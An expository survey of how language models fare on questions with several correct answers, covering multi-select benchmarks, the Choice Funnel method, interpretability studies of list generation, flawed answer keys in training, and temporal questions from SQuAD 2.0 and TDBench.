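A fairer way to measure the effect of the format is to test models on the same material twice, allowing one choice and then more than one. *AbductionBench* (November 2026) asks for the best explanation of a set of observations. Allowing more than one choice lowered the accuracy of every model. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.5-27B and two others lost between 4 and 7 points, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9, and the small Qwen3.5-2B lost 28. The proposed explanation is that a model needs a reliable estimate of its confidence in each hypothesis, not just a ranking, and small models are less able to produce one.

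Some recent models select too many options. *FrontierMat* (2026) tests models on the findings of materials science studies. Claude Opus 5.5 selected an average of 3.03 options, compared with an average of 2.33 correct ones. Four of the five general-purpose models selected every correct option plus at least one extra on 35–49% of the problems with several answers. The fifth, GPT-6 Astra, did so on 19% and left out correct options on 30%. The answer key includes only what the study supported, so some of the extra options may be true.

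An older Claude model made the opposite error on the microscope questions. Xiao and colleagues also report a score that gives partial credit to answers that miss some correct options but include no wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.2% on this measure, which implies that more than half of its failures were answers of this kind. Whether a model selects too few or too many options therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

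### Too few options or a nearly right set

Two models can both fail a question while knowing very different amounts about it. *TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 38,279 five-option questions from licensing exams in traditional Chinese medicine. Of these, 2,386 have more than one correct option, with an average of 3.50 correct options each. The study tested 29 open models with up to 14.8 billion parameters, which had to answer immediately, without reasoning. The most accurate, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 79.51% on the single-answer questions and 54.99% on those with several correct options.

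| Model | Exact match, one right option | Exact match, several | Precision | Recall | Options selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.5% | 55.0% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 3.40 |
| Qwen2-7B | 76.7% | 50.3% | 92.5% | 86.9% | 3.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.1% | 44.3% | 85.3% | 93.2% | 3.84 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.0% | 18.1% | 76.3% | 83.4% | 3.82 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 53.8% | 4.9% | 81.3% | 42.2% | 1.84 |

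Qwen2.5-14B usually chose a nearly correct set of options. Its precision and recall imply that it misjudged roughly 12% of the options. If those errors were independent, it would get all five options right 53% of the time, close to the actual 55.0%. Small errors on individual options could therefore account for about all of the 24.5-point drop, without any special weakness at questions with several answers.

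Qwen3.5-2B solved more than half of the single-answer questions, but on questions with several answers it selected only about half as many options as it should have, so it almost never had a complete set. Huang and colleagues point out that exact match understates such a model's knowledge. But precision can overstate it, because 70% of the options on these questions are correct and random choices would therefore have a precision of 70%. Gemma 3 12B's precision is only slightly better, at 76.3%.

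Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen2-7B score almost the same on single-answer questions, but Qwen3.5-9B scores 6 points lower on the rest because it selects more wrong options. An ordinary single-answer test would not have shown this difference.

### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning before answering could help a model keep track of the options it has accepted. *KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-VL-32B on 3,466 Korean exam questions with images. The version trained to reason scored 37.8% overall, and the ordinary version scored 35.7%. The gains were much larger on multiple-choice questions with several right options and on open questions.

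To find out why, Lee and colleagues read replies to questions that only the reasoning version had answered correctly. The ordinary version often solved the problem but gave only part of the answer, while the reasoning version was more likely to include every part. This suggests that reasoning helped the model give a complete answer more than it added knowledge. But in a sample of 25 mathematics and statistics questions that only the ordinary version had answered correctly, the reasoning version failed 18 of the 25 because it stopped before settling on a final answer.

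Reasoning showed less benefit in SATA-BENCH. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 37.9% with its reasoning mode on and 37.8% with it off, though the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both cases, which may have hidden some of the benefit. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored 28.2%, below the small and older Claude 3 Haiku at 35.6%. These results and those from a single pair of models in *KMMMU* support only the limited claim that reasoning can stop a model from leaving out answers it has already found but doesn't reliably lead it to the full set of correct answers.

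### One label at a time

The way a model produces its reply may explain why the whole set is hard to get. In *multi-label classification*, a model assigns any number of labels to a text, such as the emotions in a tweet. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, examined the probabilities that Llama 3 models gave to the labels each time they were about to write one. The probability of label *i* comes from its score *zᵢ* through the softmax function:

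P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

These probabilities add up to 1, so two labels can't both have a probability of 0.9, however well both fit. The labels could share the probability equally, but the larger models and those with extra training usually put nearly all of it on one label.

Suppose a tweet expresses joy and optimism. The model might first give "joy" a probability of 0.97 and "optimism" 0.01, then give "optimism" 0.96 after writing "joy". The first set of probabilities alone would wrongly suggest that the model would leave out "optimism".

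The order of the remaining labels does not reliably predict which one the model will write next either. On a set of tweets with 11 possible emotions, the second most probable label failed to come next in 48–69% of cases, depending on the model. The probabilities were also similar whether or not the model was about to write its last label, so they were little help in predicting when it would stop.

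Ma and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal state contained information about the later labels. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes the numbers inside the model as input, to predict the model's labels from its state just before the first one. For the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on a set of online comments, the probe's F1 was 0.86 for all labels but 0.44 for those after the first. On the tweets, the corresponding scores were 0.84 and 0.76, so much of the information about later labels was evidently present there, even though it wasn't apparent from the output probabilities.

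A model also gave several labels more often when more of the ten worked examples in its prompt had several labels. This fits a suggestion by Xu and colleagues that models select too few options because their training consists mainly of questions with one answer, though it doesn't prove that training is the cause.

Decision models, which return only probabilities, show the same concentration. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested Jev and two other decision models. The models put most of the probability on one correct option even when they ranked every correct option above every wrong one. They also gave different probabilities to two identical copies of a correct option, so an option's probability can't be read as the chance that it is correct.

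### Choice Funnel

If the first set of probabilities reveals only one answer, a program can ask for the next one separately. Xu and colleagues do this with a method called *Choice Funnel*:

1. The program shows the model the question and options, and reads the probability of each option letter.
2. It corrects these for the model's preference for certain letters.
3. It selects the option with the highest corrected probability and removes it from the list.
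4. After the first selection, it adds "None of the above" to the list.
5. It repeats the process until the model chooses "None of the above" or the selected option has a probability above 0.9.

The correction divides each letter's probability by the probability the model tends to give that letter regardless of content. If a model gives A a probability of 0.5 and B 0.3 on a question, but typically gives them 0.4 and 0.2, the corrected values are 1.25 and 1.5, and the program selects B.

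Choice Funnel's algorithm stops when an option's probability is above 0.9, although the paper's main text describes the opposite rule. The algorithm's rule is based on the assumption that several correct options share the probability at first, and that the last one left has nearly all of it. This conflicts with what Ma and colleagues found in larger models, where one label often has nearly all the probability from the start. In such a model, the rule could end the process after one selection. However, Choice Funnel was tested only on small models, none larger than Qwen2.5-14B, and in the smallest model that Ma and colleagues examined, the top label for tweets typically had a probability of only about 40%.

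The table compares the exact-match score of Choice Funnel with those of two simpler methods. One runs the model once and selects every option whose probability exceeds a cutoff, and the other uses a separate yes-or-no question for each option.

| Model | Single run with a cutoff | Yes or no for each option | Choice Funnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 7B | 3.0% | 25.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.3% | 25.6% | 27.8% |
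| Mistral 8B | 14.7% | 16.5% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8% | 14.9% | 19.9% |
| Bloomz 7B | 11.3% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 8.9% | 0.1% | 14.4% |

Xu and colleagues report an average improvement of 29.87% over the yes-or-no method. This is a relative figure for the five models in the table that are not trained to reason. These models' average exact match rose 4.6 points, from 18.9% to 23.5%.

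The models stopped selecting options mainly by choosing "None of the above." Without that option, exact match fell to 3.8% for Phi-3 7B and 0.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the probability rule barely lowered either model's score. These small models can therefore detect, at least some of the time, that no right options remain. But even the best Choice Funnel score is well below the 41.8% that o3 reached with an ordinary prompt.

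### Judging each option separately

Asking about one option at a time lets each option have any probability from 0 to 1, regardless of the others, so three correct options can all have 0.9. This requires one run of the model per option, each with the full text of the question. On SATA-BENCH, it took 15,517 runs for 1,650 questions, or 9.4 per question, compared with about 3.3 for Choice Funnel.

The benefit of asking about each option separately varied widely. Exact match rose by about 20 points for Phi-3 7B and Qwen2.5-14B but by less than 2 for Mistral 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Bloomz 7B. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, exact match fell almost to zero. That model found 89.5% of the right options, but only 40.3% of those it accepted were right, so it had gone from selecting too few options to selecting too many. Small errors also still add up, because an exact match requires every judgement to be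 correct.

Ma and colleagues also found mixed results with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Asking about each label separately made the model's probabilities much less prone to confident mistakes. F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.43 for emotions but fell from 0.59 to 0.51 for moral themes, compared with the labels the model wrote normally. Another method needs less computation. It lets the model write its labels as usual and takes the highest probability each label reached at any step. Its F1 was 0.39 for emotions and 0.63 for moral themes. For the decision models, separate questions lowered exact match in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Removing the competition between options evidently doesn't make the individual judgements accurate.

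A model could instead judge every option within one reply. Xu and colleagues tried this with the one-by-one prompt mentioned earlier, and it did not raise exact match. However, the printed prompt opens with a request for "the best answer" from four candidates and only later mentions "the correct answers", which may have led models to select too few options.

The form of the reply may matter more than the instruction to consider each option. *Exploring Limitations of LLM Capabilities with Multi-Problem Evaluation* (Wang, Kodner and Rambow, 2025) tested seven models by giving them several texts at once. The models labelled every text in one reply about as well as they labelled the texts separately. They did much worse when they had to list the numbers of the texts in each class, although both tasks require the same judgements. Asking for "true" or "false" beside every option, instead of a list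 of the correct letters, might therefore improve the result while still needing only one reply.

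## Listing every correct answer without options

Someone who asks for the states of Germany doesn't usually supply a list to choose from. The model has to produce each answer itself, avoid repeats and decide when the list is complete. If it were given options, it could stop after checking the last one.

Each answer depends on the ones already written, and the model can stop after any of them. If each answer counts as one step, the probability of writing the list e₁, …, eₖ and then stopping is

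P(list) = P(e₁) × P(e₂ | e₁) × … × P(eₖ | e₁, …, eₖ₋₁) × P(stop | e₁, …, eₖ)

Even a small chance of stopping early makes a long list likely to be incomplete. A model with a 2% chance of stopping after each answer would list all 16 German states 74% of the time, but all 118 chemical elements only 9% of the time. A model can count its answers against a known total, such as 16 for the German states, but most sets have no well-known size.

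A model that lists answers from memory may miss some because it never learned them. If it lists them from a document instead, every answer is in the text, and the difficulty is finding them all.

### How a model avoids repeating an answer

In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied how Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B list facts from memory. They asked the models for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They analysed only the replies with three correct answers, which made up about 70% of replies for cities and 10–15% for songs and films.

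Each layer of these models has two parts. *Attention* copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) processes the information at that position. Both parts raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens. Yan and Jia measured these changes layer by layer at the point where the model was about to write an answer. Suppose the request is for three cities in China and the model has already written "Beijing":

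1. In the middle layers, attention copies information about China to the current position.
2. The MLPs use it to raise the scores of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, even though Beijing is already on the list.
3. From about layer 28 of 32, attention to the word "Beijing" lowers Beijing's score, and the MLPs lower it further.
4. In the last layers, both parts raise the scores of the remaining cities, and the model writes "Shanghai".

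Yan and Jia call this *promote-then-suppress*. The MLPs promoted all three cities at every step, so the model was not recalling a different city each time.

To test which words the model depends on when it lists answers, the researchers added noise to its representation of the country or of the earlier answers, then restored single components to their original values. Restoring the most important components raised the probability of the next answer by about 0.55 in both cases, so the model needs both the country and the earlier answers.

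In the other intervention, the researchers blocked attention from the current position to particular words and measured how the MLPs' output changed. With the country blocked, the MLPs promoted the answers less. With "Beijing" blocked, the MLPs suppressed Beijing less but also promoted Shanghai and Guangzhou less. The earlier answers therefore help the model recall new ones as well as avoid repeats.

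The request fixed the number of answers at three, and the analysis left out every failed reply. The mechanism explains how a model avoids repeating itself, but not what makes it stop or leave an answer out.

### The usual order of a set

If earlier answers help a model recall later ones, it may matter which answers come first. In *The Canonical Order Problem*, Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested this with 37 sets that have a customary order, such as the German states (alphabetical) and the US presidents (chronological). They wrote the beginning of the model's list and let the model continue. The table gives the average F1 for two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Small sets have fewer than 15 members and large ones more than 50.

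| Start of the list | 12B, small sets | 12B, large sets | 27B, small sets | 27B, large sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.5% | 80.9% | 86.4% | 85.1% |
| The usual first item | 92.2% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 83.4% |
| One random item | 90.1% | 72.8% | 88.6% | 81.6% |
| Several items, shuffled | 84.7% | 48.2% | 83.9% | 57.5% |

Shuffling the items hurt performance most, especially in large sets. Gemma 3 12B normally lists all 16 German states in alphabetical order, but when it had to continue from nine states in random order, it tended to leave out Bremen. The researchers call this dependence on the usual order the *canonical order problem*, and they suggest it arises because training texts nearly always list such sets in the same order.

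The experiment has no condition in which the model continues from several items in their usual order. Part of the loss may therefore come from working out which items are still missing, which is harder when the given ones are scattered through the set. Starting with a single random item is a cleaner test. On large sets, the 12B model did about 10 points worse with a random first item than with the usual one, while the 27B model did less than 2 points worse.

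The order is also visible inside the model. Schrader and colleagues ranked the remaining members of 12 sets by their scores in each layer of the 12B model. When the list began with the usual first item, the ranking in the later layers correlated at about 0.5 with the customary order. When it began with the last item, the correlation was much weaker, and the model did not simply run through the set backwards. They describe three phases in which the model retrieves the members, sorts them and selects the next one.

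This also suggests one way a model can omit an answer it knows. When a model listed Formula 1 world champions, three drivers it left out had ranked high among the candidates early on. At each step another name ranked higher, so the model never wrote theirs. This evidence is limited because the researchers tracked only the first token of each name, which different names can share.

### Judging answers and listing them

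Asking a model about each candidate separately can show whether it knows more correct answers than it lists. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared listing answers with judging them one at a time on several tasks. In one task, the model saw 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "ends in s". It either listed every word that fit the rule or answered yes or no for one word at a time. The candidates were visible in both cases, so the model didn't have to recall any. It answered without reasoning first.

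| Model | F1, judging each word | F1, listing the words | F1, writing a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.60 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.76 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.77 | 0.48 | not tested |

F1 gives partial credit, so the gap doesn't come from small errors adding up, as it can with exact match. A second task used lists of integers and rules such as "is prime". The models judged single numbers almost perfectly (F1 of 0.94 to 1.00) but scored only 0.66 to 0.79 when listing the numbers that fit the rule.

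The last column shows the results when each model wrote a short program to apply the rule and a computer ran it on the 15 words. Even the smallest model did this almost perfectly. The prompt stated the rule, so the models only had to translate it into code, but the results show that they understood what the rule required.

The way a model writes its answer explains part of the gap. Of the words the 3B model listed, 42% weren't among the 15 it was given, compared with 1% for the 14B model. Chen and colleagues also had models mark every word as fitting or not in a single reply, which removes the need to copy words or decide when to stop. F1 rose by 0.09 for the 3B model, 0.02 for the 7B model and 0.13 for the 14B model, but remained at least 0.23 below the score for judging words separately.

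Reasoning closed most of the gap. Without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.88 at listing words. With a low level of reasoning, they scored 0.98 and 0.96, about as high as when they judged words one at a time. A model that reasons can check each word before it writes the list. The low scores in the table therefore apply to models that answer without reasoning, and are weak evidence of what current reasoning models can do with a visible list and a clear rule.

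#### Tests for computer programs

Nobody can list every correct program for a task, so programmers define the set indirectly with a *test suite*, a collection of inputs and expected outputs. A program passes if it produces every expected output. Chen and colleagues had models write test suites for 164 programming problems, then ran the suites on 1,560 correct and 904 incorrect solutions. The same models also judged whether individual solutions were correct.

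| Model | F1, judging solutions | Correct solutions that passed the suite | Incorrect solutions that failed it | F1 of the suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.76 | 33% | 94% | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 19% | 98% | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.74 | 29% | 97% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.90 | 42% | 97% | 0.59 |

The suites rejected most of the correct solutions, but for a different reason than an incomplete list would. In a separate run with the 14B model, 115 of the 164 suites ran properly but rejected even the reference solution, mostly because the model had worked out the wrong expected output for at least one input, which is enough to make a suite reject every correct program.

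When the researchers replaced the wrong outputs with those of the reference solution, the share of suites that accepted that solution rose from 21% to 69%. The repaired suites still rejected about 95% of the incorrect solutions. The model had therefore chosen useful inputs but had often miscalculated the outputs. Many of the suites that still rejected the reference solution required an error message for inputs the problem never mentioned.

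Reasoning helped less reliably here than with the word lists. On 80 of the problems, reasoning raised the F1 of Claude Opus 4.8's suites from 0.65 to 0.86, still below the 0.96 the model scored when judging solutions. The F1 of GPT-5.1's suites went from 0.56 to 0.48, a difference that could be due to chance.

#### Missing answers are hard to notice

A reviewer can see a wrong word in an answer key but has to think of a missing one. Chen and colleagues took lists of synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning, added two wrong words or deleted two right ones, and gave the lists to models. Qwen2.5-7B caught 71% of the added words but restored only 10% of the deleted ones. Qwen2.5-72B restored 37.5%, but it also added an average of 5.5 unlisted words to each list that had nothing deleted.

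The same weakness may affect real answer keys. In a collection of school exercises with keys written by language models, an automatic grader attributed 316 errors to missing answers and 33 to wrong ones. This evidence is weak because, when the grader marked the same open-ended answers again, it failed only a quarter of those it had failed the first time.

#### The cost of a faulty key in training

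In one common form of training, a model writes answers and a program rewards those that match a key, so a faulty key rewards the wrong answers. To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues trained some copies of Qwen2.5-3B on keys written by Qwen2.5-14B and others on the full reference key. They ran each comparison six times.

| Task | Right answers in the model's key | Accuracy before training | After training on the model's key | After training on the full key |
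|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a word with a stated meaning | 51% | 56.7% | 72.6% | 91.1% |
| Give a number that fits a rule | 93% | 88.8% | 95.3% | 97.2% |

The faulty keys lowered scores by 18.5 points on words and 1.9 points on numbers. The drop on words is hard to interpret because the test accepted only WordNet's synonyms. WordNet leaves out some valid synonyms, and the copies trained on the full key had seen exactly the answers that the test accepted. The number task avoids this problem because a computer can check answers against the rule. The 1.9-point drop is therefore the more reliable estimate, but it applies only to an easy task where the model's key was nearly complete.

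The model's key left out half of the synonyms, but only about 12% of the trained model's correct answers went unrewarded, because the model mostly gave common words that the key included. The key's wrong entries mattered more. Before training, about a quarter of the rewarded answers were not in WordNet.

### Lists from memory

Real questions often require a model to compile a long list before it can answer. *MONACO* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,315 such questions, for example which books by Gabriel García Márquez are based on real historical events. The evidence for each question is spread over 43 Wikipedia pages on average. Of 15 models that answered from memory, o3 did best, with an F1 of 61.2% (precision 68.1%, recall 59.5%), and 38.7% of its answers were perfect. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, so the scores probably understate what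 current models can do.

The benchmark also contains 8,549 intermediate questions whose answers are lists. Wolfson and colleagues told GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B to give every answer.

| Correct answers | Questions | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | Llama 3 70B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | 1,312 | 72.8% | 65.6% | 59.8% |
| 21–100 | 1,206 | 80.1% | 53.5% | 47.6% |
| 101–500 | 137 | 79.8% | 27.6% | 28.2% |
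| More than 500 | 18 | 80.8% | 2.5% | 19.0% |

GPT-4o's precision stayed high as the lists grew, but its recall fell sharply. It had higher recall than Llama 3 70B on lists of up to 100 answers, so it is unlikely to have learned far fewer of the answers than Llama on the longest lists. It probably stopped listing answers sooner, although 18 questions are too few to be sure.

Models answering from memory also often gave incomplete lists in *Evaluating List Construction and Temporal Understanding capabilities of Large Language Models* (Dumitru et al., 2025), which asked for every team an athlete had played for or every political office a person had held, with dates. The answer keys can be incomplete too. An example key for Joe Biden lists his time as president, vice president and senator, but omits his earlier seat on the New Castle County Council. A model that included it would lose precision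 for giving a correct answer.

*SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about human genes, including which proteins are related to a gene and where in the body it is active. On questions with several right answers, precision was almost always higher than recall, and differences in F1 between models followed recall more closely than precision. The paper describes these questions as multiple choice, so the models probably selected from printed options. If so, this is another case of models selecting too few options rather than failing to recall answers.

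### Lists from documents

A model that is given the evidence doesn't have to remember the answers, but its list may still be incomplete. When Wolfson and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the relevant Wikipedia passages and tables, its F1 rose from 49.0% to only 58.7%. The model still had to combine a large amount of text, and some questions also required calculations.

When a simple keyword search supplied 20 passages instead, F1 fell to 37.3%, below the model's score when it answered from memory. Twenty passages can't cover a question whose evidence is on dozens of pages, and the model may have relied too heavily on the passages it was given. The study didn't include search agents, which can run a new search for each part of a question.

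In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, Chen and Fleming (2026) used a simpler task, asking models to list all the components of a certain kind, such as sensors, in the description of a patented device. With a single query, the models found 65.6% of them on average. Merging the results of four differently worded queries, each asking for the complete list, raised this share to 92.1%.

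The models could therefore find most of the components they had missed at first. If the four queries had missed components independently, together they would have missed only 1.4% (0.344⁴). They actually missed 7.9%, so some components were hard to find however the researchers asked. Merging also collects wrong answers, which the method removes by having the model vote on each candidate.

Chen and Fleming argue that a model writing a list in one pass has no criterion for deciding whether the list is complete. When the answers come from a document, a program can provide one by asking the model about each section in turn. A model answering from memory has no sections to go through, although a list of categories, such as the decades of an artist's career, might serve a similar purpose.

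### Why answers are missing

A model may omit a correct answer because it can't recall the answer, stopped too soon, or took the question as a request for examples. The studies contain evidence on all three explanations, whose relative importance varies by task.

Failure to recall seems to matter for synonyms. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues merged ten lists from the same model, and the combined list contained at most 55% of the correct answers. The paper's table labels this result as the word-list task, but the scores match the synonym task. Asking the same model to check the merged candidates didn't reliably improve F1. Repeating the question worked far better for the patents, where the input contained the answers.

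Stopping too soon fits GPT-4o's results on very long lists, but it doesn't explain the poor results on the 15-word lists, where an average of 4.9 words satisfied the rule. A version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training listed 8.5 words on average, and its F1 score was only 0.38. The instruction-trained version, with its normal prompt format, listed 5.5 and scored 0.42. Both models listed enough words, but many were wrong, so longer lists would not have helped.

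A short list can also be a sensible reply. Someone who asks which cities are in China probably doesn't want hundreds of names. That doesn't justify most of the omissions described here, because the prompts asked for complete lists. But when a complete list would have more than 500 entries, a model may leave some out because it has learned from ordinary conversations that people don't want replies that long.

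Follow-up questions could help separate the three explanations. If a model adds correct answers when asked "Are there any others?", it had stopped too soon or had treated the original question as a request for examples. If it adds none, but accepts the missing answers when shown them one at a time, it can recognize them but couldn't recall them. If it rejects them, it may never have learned them.

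## Matching words in the context instead of applying the constraint

A text that accompanies a question can make a wrong answer look right. Suppose a traveller has the airport's list of Tuesday departures and asks which flight leaves exactly two hours after 11:30. The answer is "none", because nothing leaves at 13:30. But a solver that searches the list for "11:30" finds the first Paris flight and may return that. Here 11:30 is a *surface cue*, meaning a word, name, date or time that appears in both the question and the text and suggests an answer without showing that it is correct.

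If the traveller had asked which flight leaves at 11:30, the same search would have found the right answer. A test can distinguish matching words from applying the constraint only if the two methods give different answers.

### A reading test that always had an answer

In the original SQuAD, a reading test from 2016, the answer to every question was a phrase in an accompanying Wikipedia paragraph. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) pointed out that a system only had to pick the phrase that seemed most related to the question, and didn't have to check that the paragraph supported that answer. If a question asked for a company and the paragraph named only one, matching the type of answer was enough.

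To prevent this, they paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that the paragraphs don't answer, and combined them with the existing questions to make SQuAD 2.0. Each new question had to fit the topic of its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it, then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A crowdworker asked for the treaty's name, and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

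The best system tested had an F1 of 85.8% on the original SQuAD, close to the human score of 91.2%. On SQuAD 2.0, it scored 66.3% even after training on unanswerable questions, compared with 89.5% for people and 48.9% for a program that declined every question. The handwritten unanswerable questions were also harder than ones a program made by changing names, numbers and other words in existing questions. The best score was 89.6% with the program's questions and 67.6% on a comparable set with handwritten ones.

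The crowdworkers had picked out a tempting phrase in each paragraph as a wrong answer. About half of the systems' wrong answers to the unanswerable questions were exactly these phrases, which is what matching would produce. But the same was true of people's wrong answers, and a careless reader might choose the tempting phrase for many reasons.

Most of these questions are unanswerable because the text leaves out the information, not because the correct answer is "none". For example, the 1937 treaty has a name, but the paragraph doesn't give it. A complete table, by contrast, can justify the answer "none".

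### Building questions from dated tables

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, present TDBench, a benchmark that generates questions from tables whose rows each have a start date and an end date. The tables cover subjects such as political offices, athletes' teams and the Olympic Games. TDBench builds a question in four steps:

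1. It uses a rule about the table to choose what to ask. A country has only one president at a time, for example, so the country, the office and a date together determine a name.
2. It adds a condition on the dates, based on one of 13 possible relations between two periods. The condition might require a term to end before a certain day, or to start before one day and end after another.
3. GPT-4o translates the resulting database query into ordinary English.
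4. The database runs the query, and the result becomes the answer key.

Nobody has to decide in advance how many answers a question will have. The query returns every row that meets the condition, and changing the condition can change the number of answers. These three rows are enough to show how:

| President | Term began | Term ended |
|---|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush | January 20, 1989 | January 20, 1993 |
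| Bill Clinton | January 20, 1993 | January 20, 2001 |
| George W. Bush | January 20, 2001 | January 20, 2009 |

In this small table, two presidents' terms ended before 2005. Only Clinton's ended exactly half a year before July 20, 2001, and none ended exactly half a year before January 20, 2001.

In the main version of the test, the prompt includes the rows for everyone who has held the office, along with some unrelated rows. The instructions tell the model to reply "No answer" if there is no valid answer, to list the answers if there are several, and to reply "unsure" if it doesn't know. So when there is no valid answer, the prompt contains the evidence for that and allows the model to say so.

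### The Clinton example

The last of the three questions is an example from Kim and colleagues, who ask which US president's term ended exactly half a year before January 20, 2001. A solver that applies the constraint first calculates the date:

January 20, 2001 − 6 months = July 20, 2000

It then looks for a term that ended on that day. Clinton's term ended six months later, and his predecessor's and successor's ended in 1993 and 2009, so the answer is "none". Counting back 182 or 183 days instead gives July 22 or July 21, and no term ended on either of those days.

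One model, which Kim and colleagues don't name, answered "Bill Clinton". They suggest it probably matched the date in the question with the date Clinton's term ended, instead of working out what "exactly half a year" required. They take this as a sign that models may rely more on surface cues than on reasoning about time.

Matching the date is a plausible explanation of this one reply, but it can't be the whole explanation. January 20, 2001 appears in two rows, as the end of Clinton's term and as the start of George W. Bush's, so the date alone would not favor Clinton. If the model did match the date, it must also have used the word "ended", which means it applied part of the constraint and ignored the rest.

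A model could also answer "Clinton" by making the opposite mistake. It could correctly calculate the date as July 20, 2000, then name Clinton because he was in office that day, instead of looking for a president whose term ended then. The reply alone doesn't show which part of the constraint the model missed.

### Accuracy with several answers, one and none

TDBench put the table rows in the prompt and measured how often models replied correctly to its Wikipedia questions, grouped by how many answers each question had.

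| Model | Several answers | One answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.1% | 67.8% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2-72B | 48.3% | 63.4% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4 | 60.3% | 61.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.6% | 69.1% | 44.2% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 22.5% | 46.9% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 49.7% | 61.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.4% | 43.3% | 17.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.2% | 49.9% | 7.8% |

Every model did best on questions with one answer. GPT-4 and Gemma 2 27B were almost equally accurate on those, but GPT-4 was more than twice as accurate when there was no answer. GPT-4o did worst on questions with several answers. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. The prompt also asked for a short, direct answer, which left little room for calculation.

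Kim and colleagues don't report how often models replied "No answer" to questions that had an answer. Part of the difference between GPT-4o and Mixtral could therefore be that GPT-4o was more likely to reply "No answer" whether or not a question had an answer.

A correct name doesn't prove that the model applied the constraint either. TDBench requires models to give the dates behind their answers and scores those too. GPT-4o gave the right name for 67.8% of single-answer questions, but the right name with the right dates for only 43.7%. Some of the gap may come from replies that left out the dates, which the scoring counts as wrong.

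#### Without the rows, and with invented records

If models fail because they match dates in the prompt, removing the rows should help. Kim and colleagues also asked the same kind of question without rows, so models had to answer from memory. In another test, they supplied rows from invented patient records and asked about doctors and medication. The table shows accuracy on the questions with no answer.

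| Model | Real rows supplied | No rows | Invented rows supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.4% | 37.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 49.1% | 20.1% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4 | 45.0% | 19.0% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.2% | 22.0% | 98.8% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 25.1% | 20.9% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 20.0% | 6.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.9% | 56.8% | 100.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.8% | 28.9% | 27.1% |

Only GPT-3.5 and Mixtral did better without the rows. The other six models did worse, so matching dates in the supplied text can't be the main reason they failed in that version. They may still have matched the question with dates learned in training. A model that lacks the facts may output "No answer" because of uncertainty, which could also explain why GPT-3.5 and Mixtral improved.

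With the invented records, seven of the eight models answered at least 91% of these questions correctly. Those records also contained dates, so dates in the prompt aren't enough to mislead most of the models. Kim and colleagues suggest that models rely more on the supplied dates when they have no prior knowledge to interfere. If so, prior knowledge may be part of the problem with real presidents. But the comparison changes the subject and the questions as well as the familiarity of the facts. The same models answered only 17.6–59.8% of the single-answer questions about the invented patients correctly, so they weren't better at reading dates in general.

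Reasoning also had mixed effects when models answered from memory. Worked examples that showed step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy on questions with no answer from 19.0% to 51.6%, and its score on single-answer questions, counting both name and dates, from 61.3% to 65.9%. GPT-4 seems to have become better at telling which questions had answers. With more detailed examples, GPT-3.5 reached 97.1% on questions with no answer but fell from 38.7% to 12.7% on single-answer questions. Most of its apparent progress probably came from answering "No answer" to almost every question.

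### Other explanations for the wrong answers

Some errors may instead come from date arithmetic. A model may understand that it has to go back six months but miscalculate the date or compare it incorrectly with the rows. The models in TDBench did well on simple conditions such as "in 2025" and poorly on those that required checking both the start and the end of a term. Complicated conditions would cause errors even in a solver that ignored surface cues.

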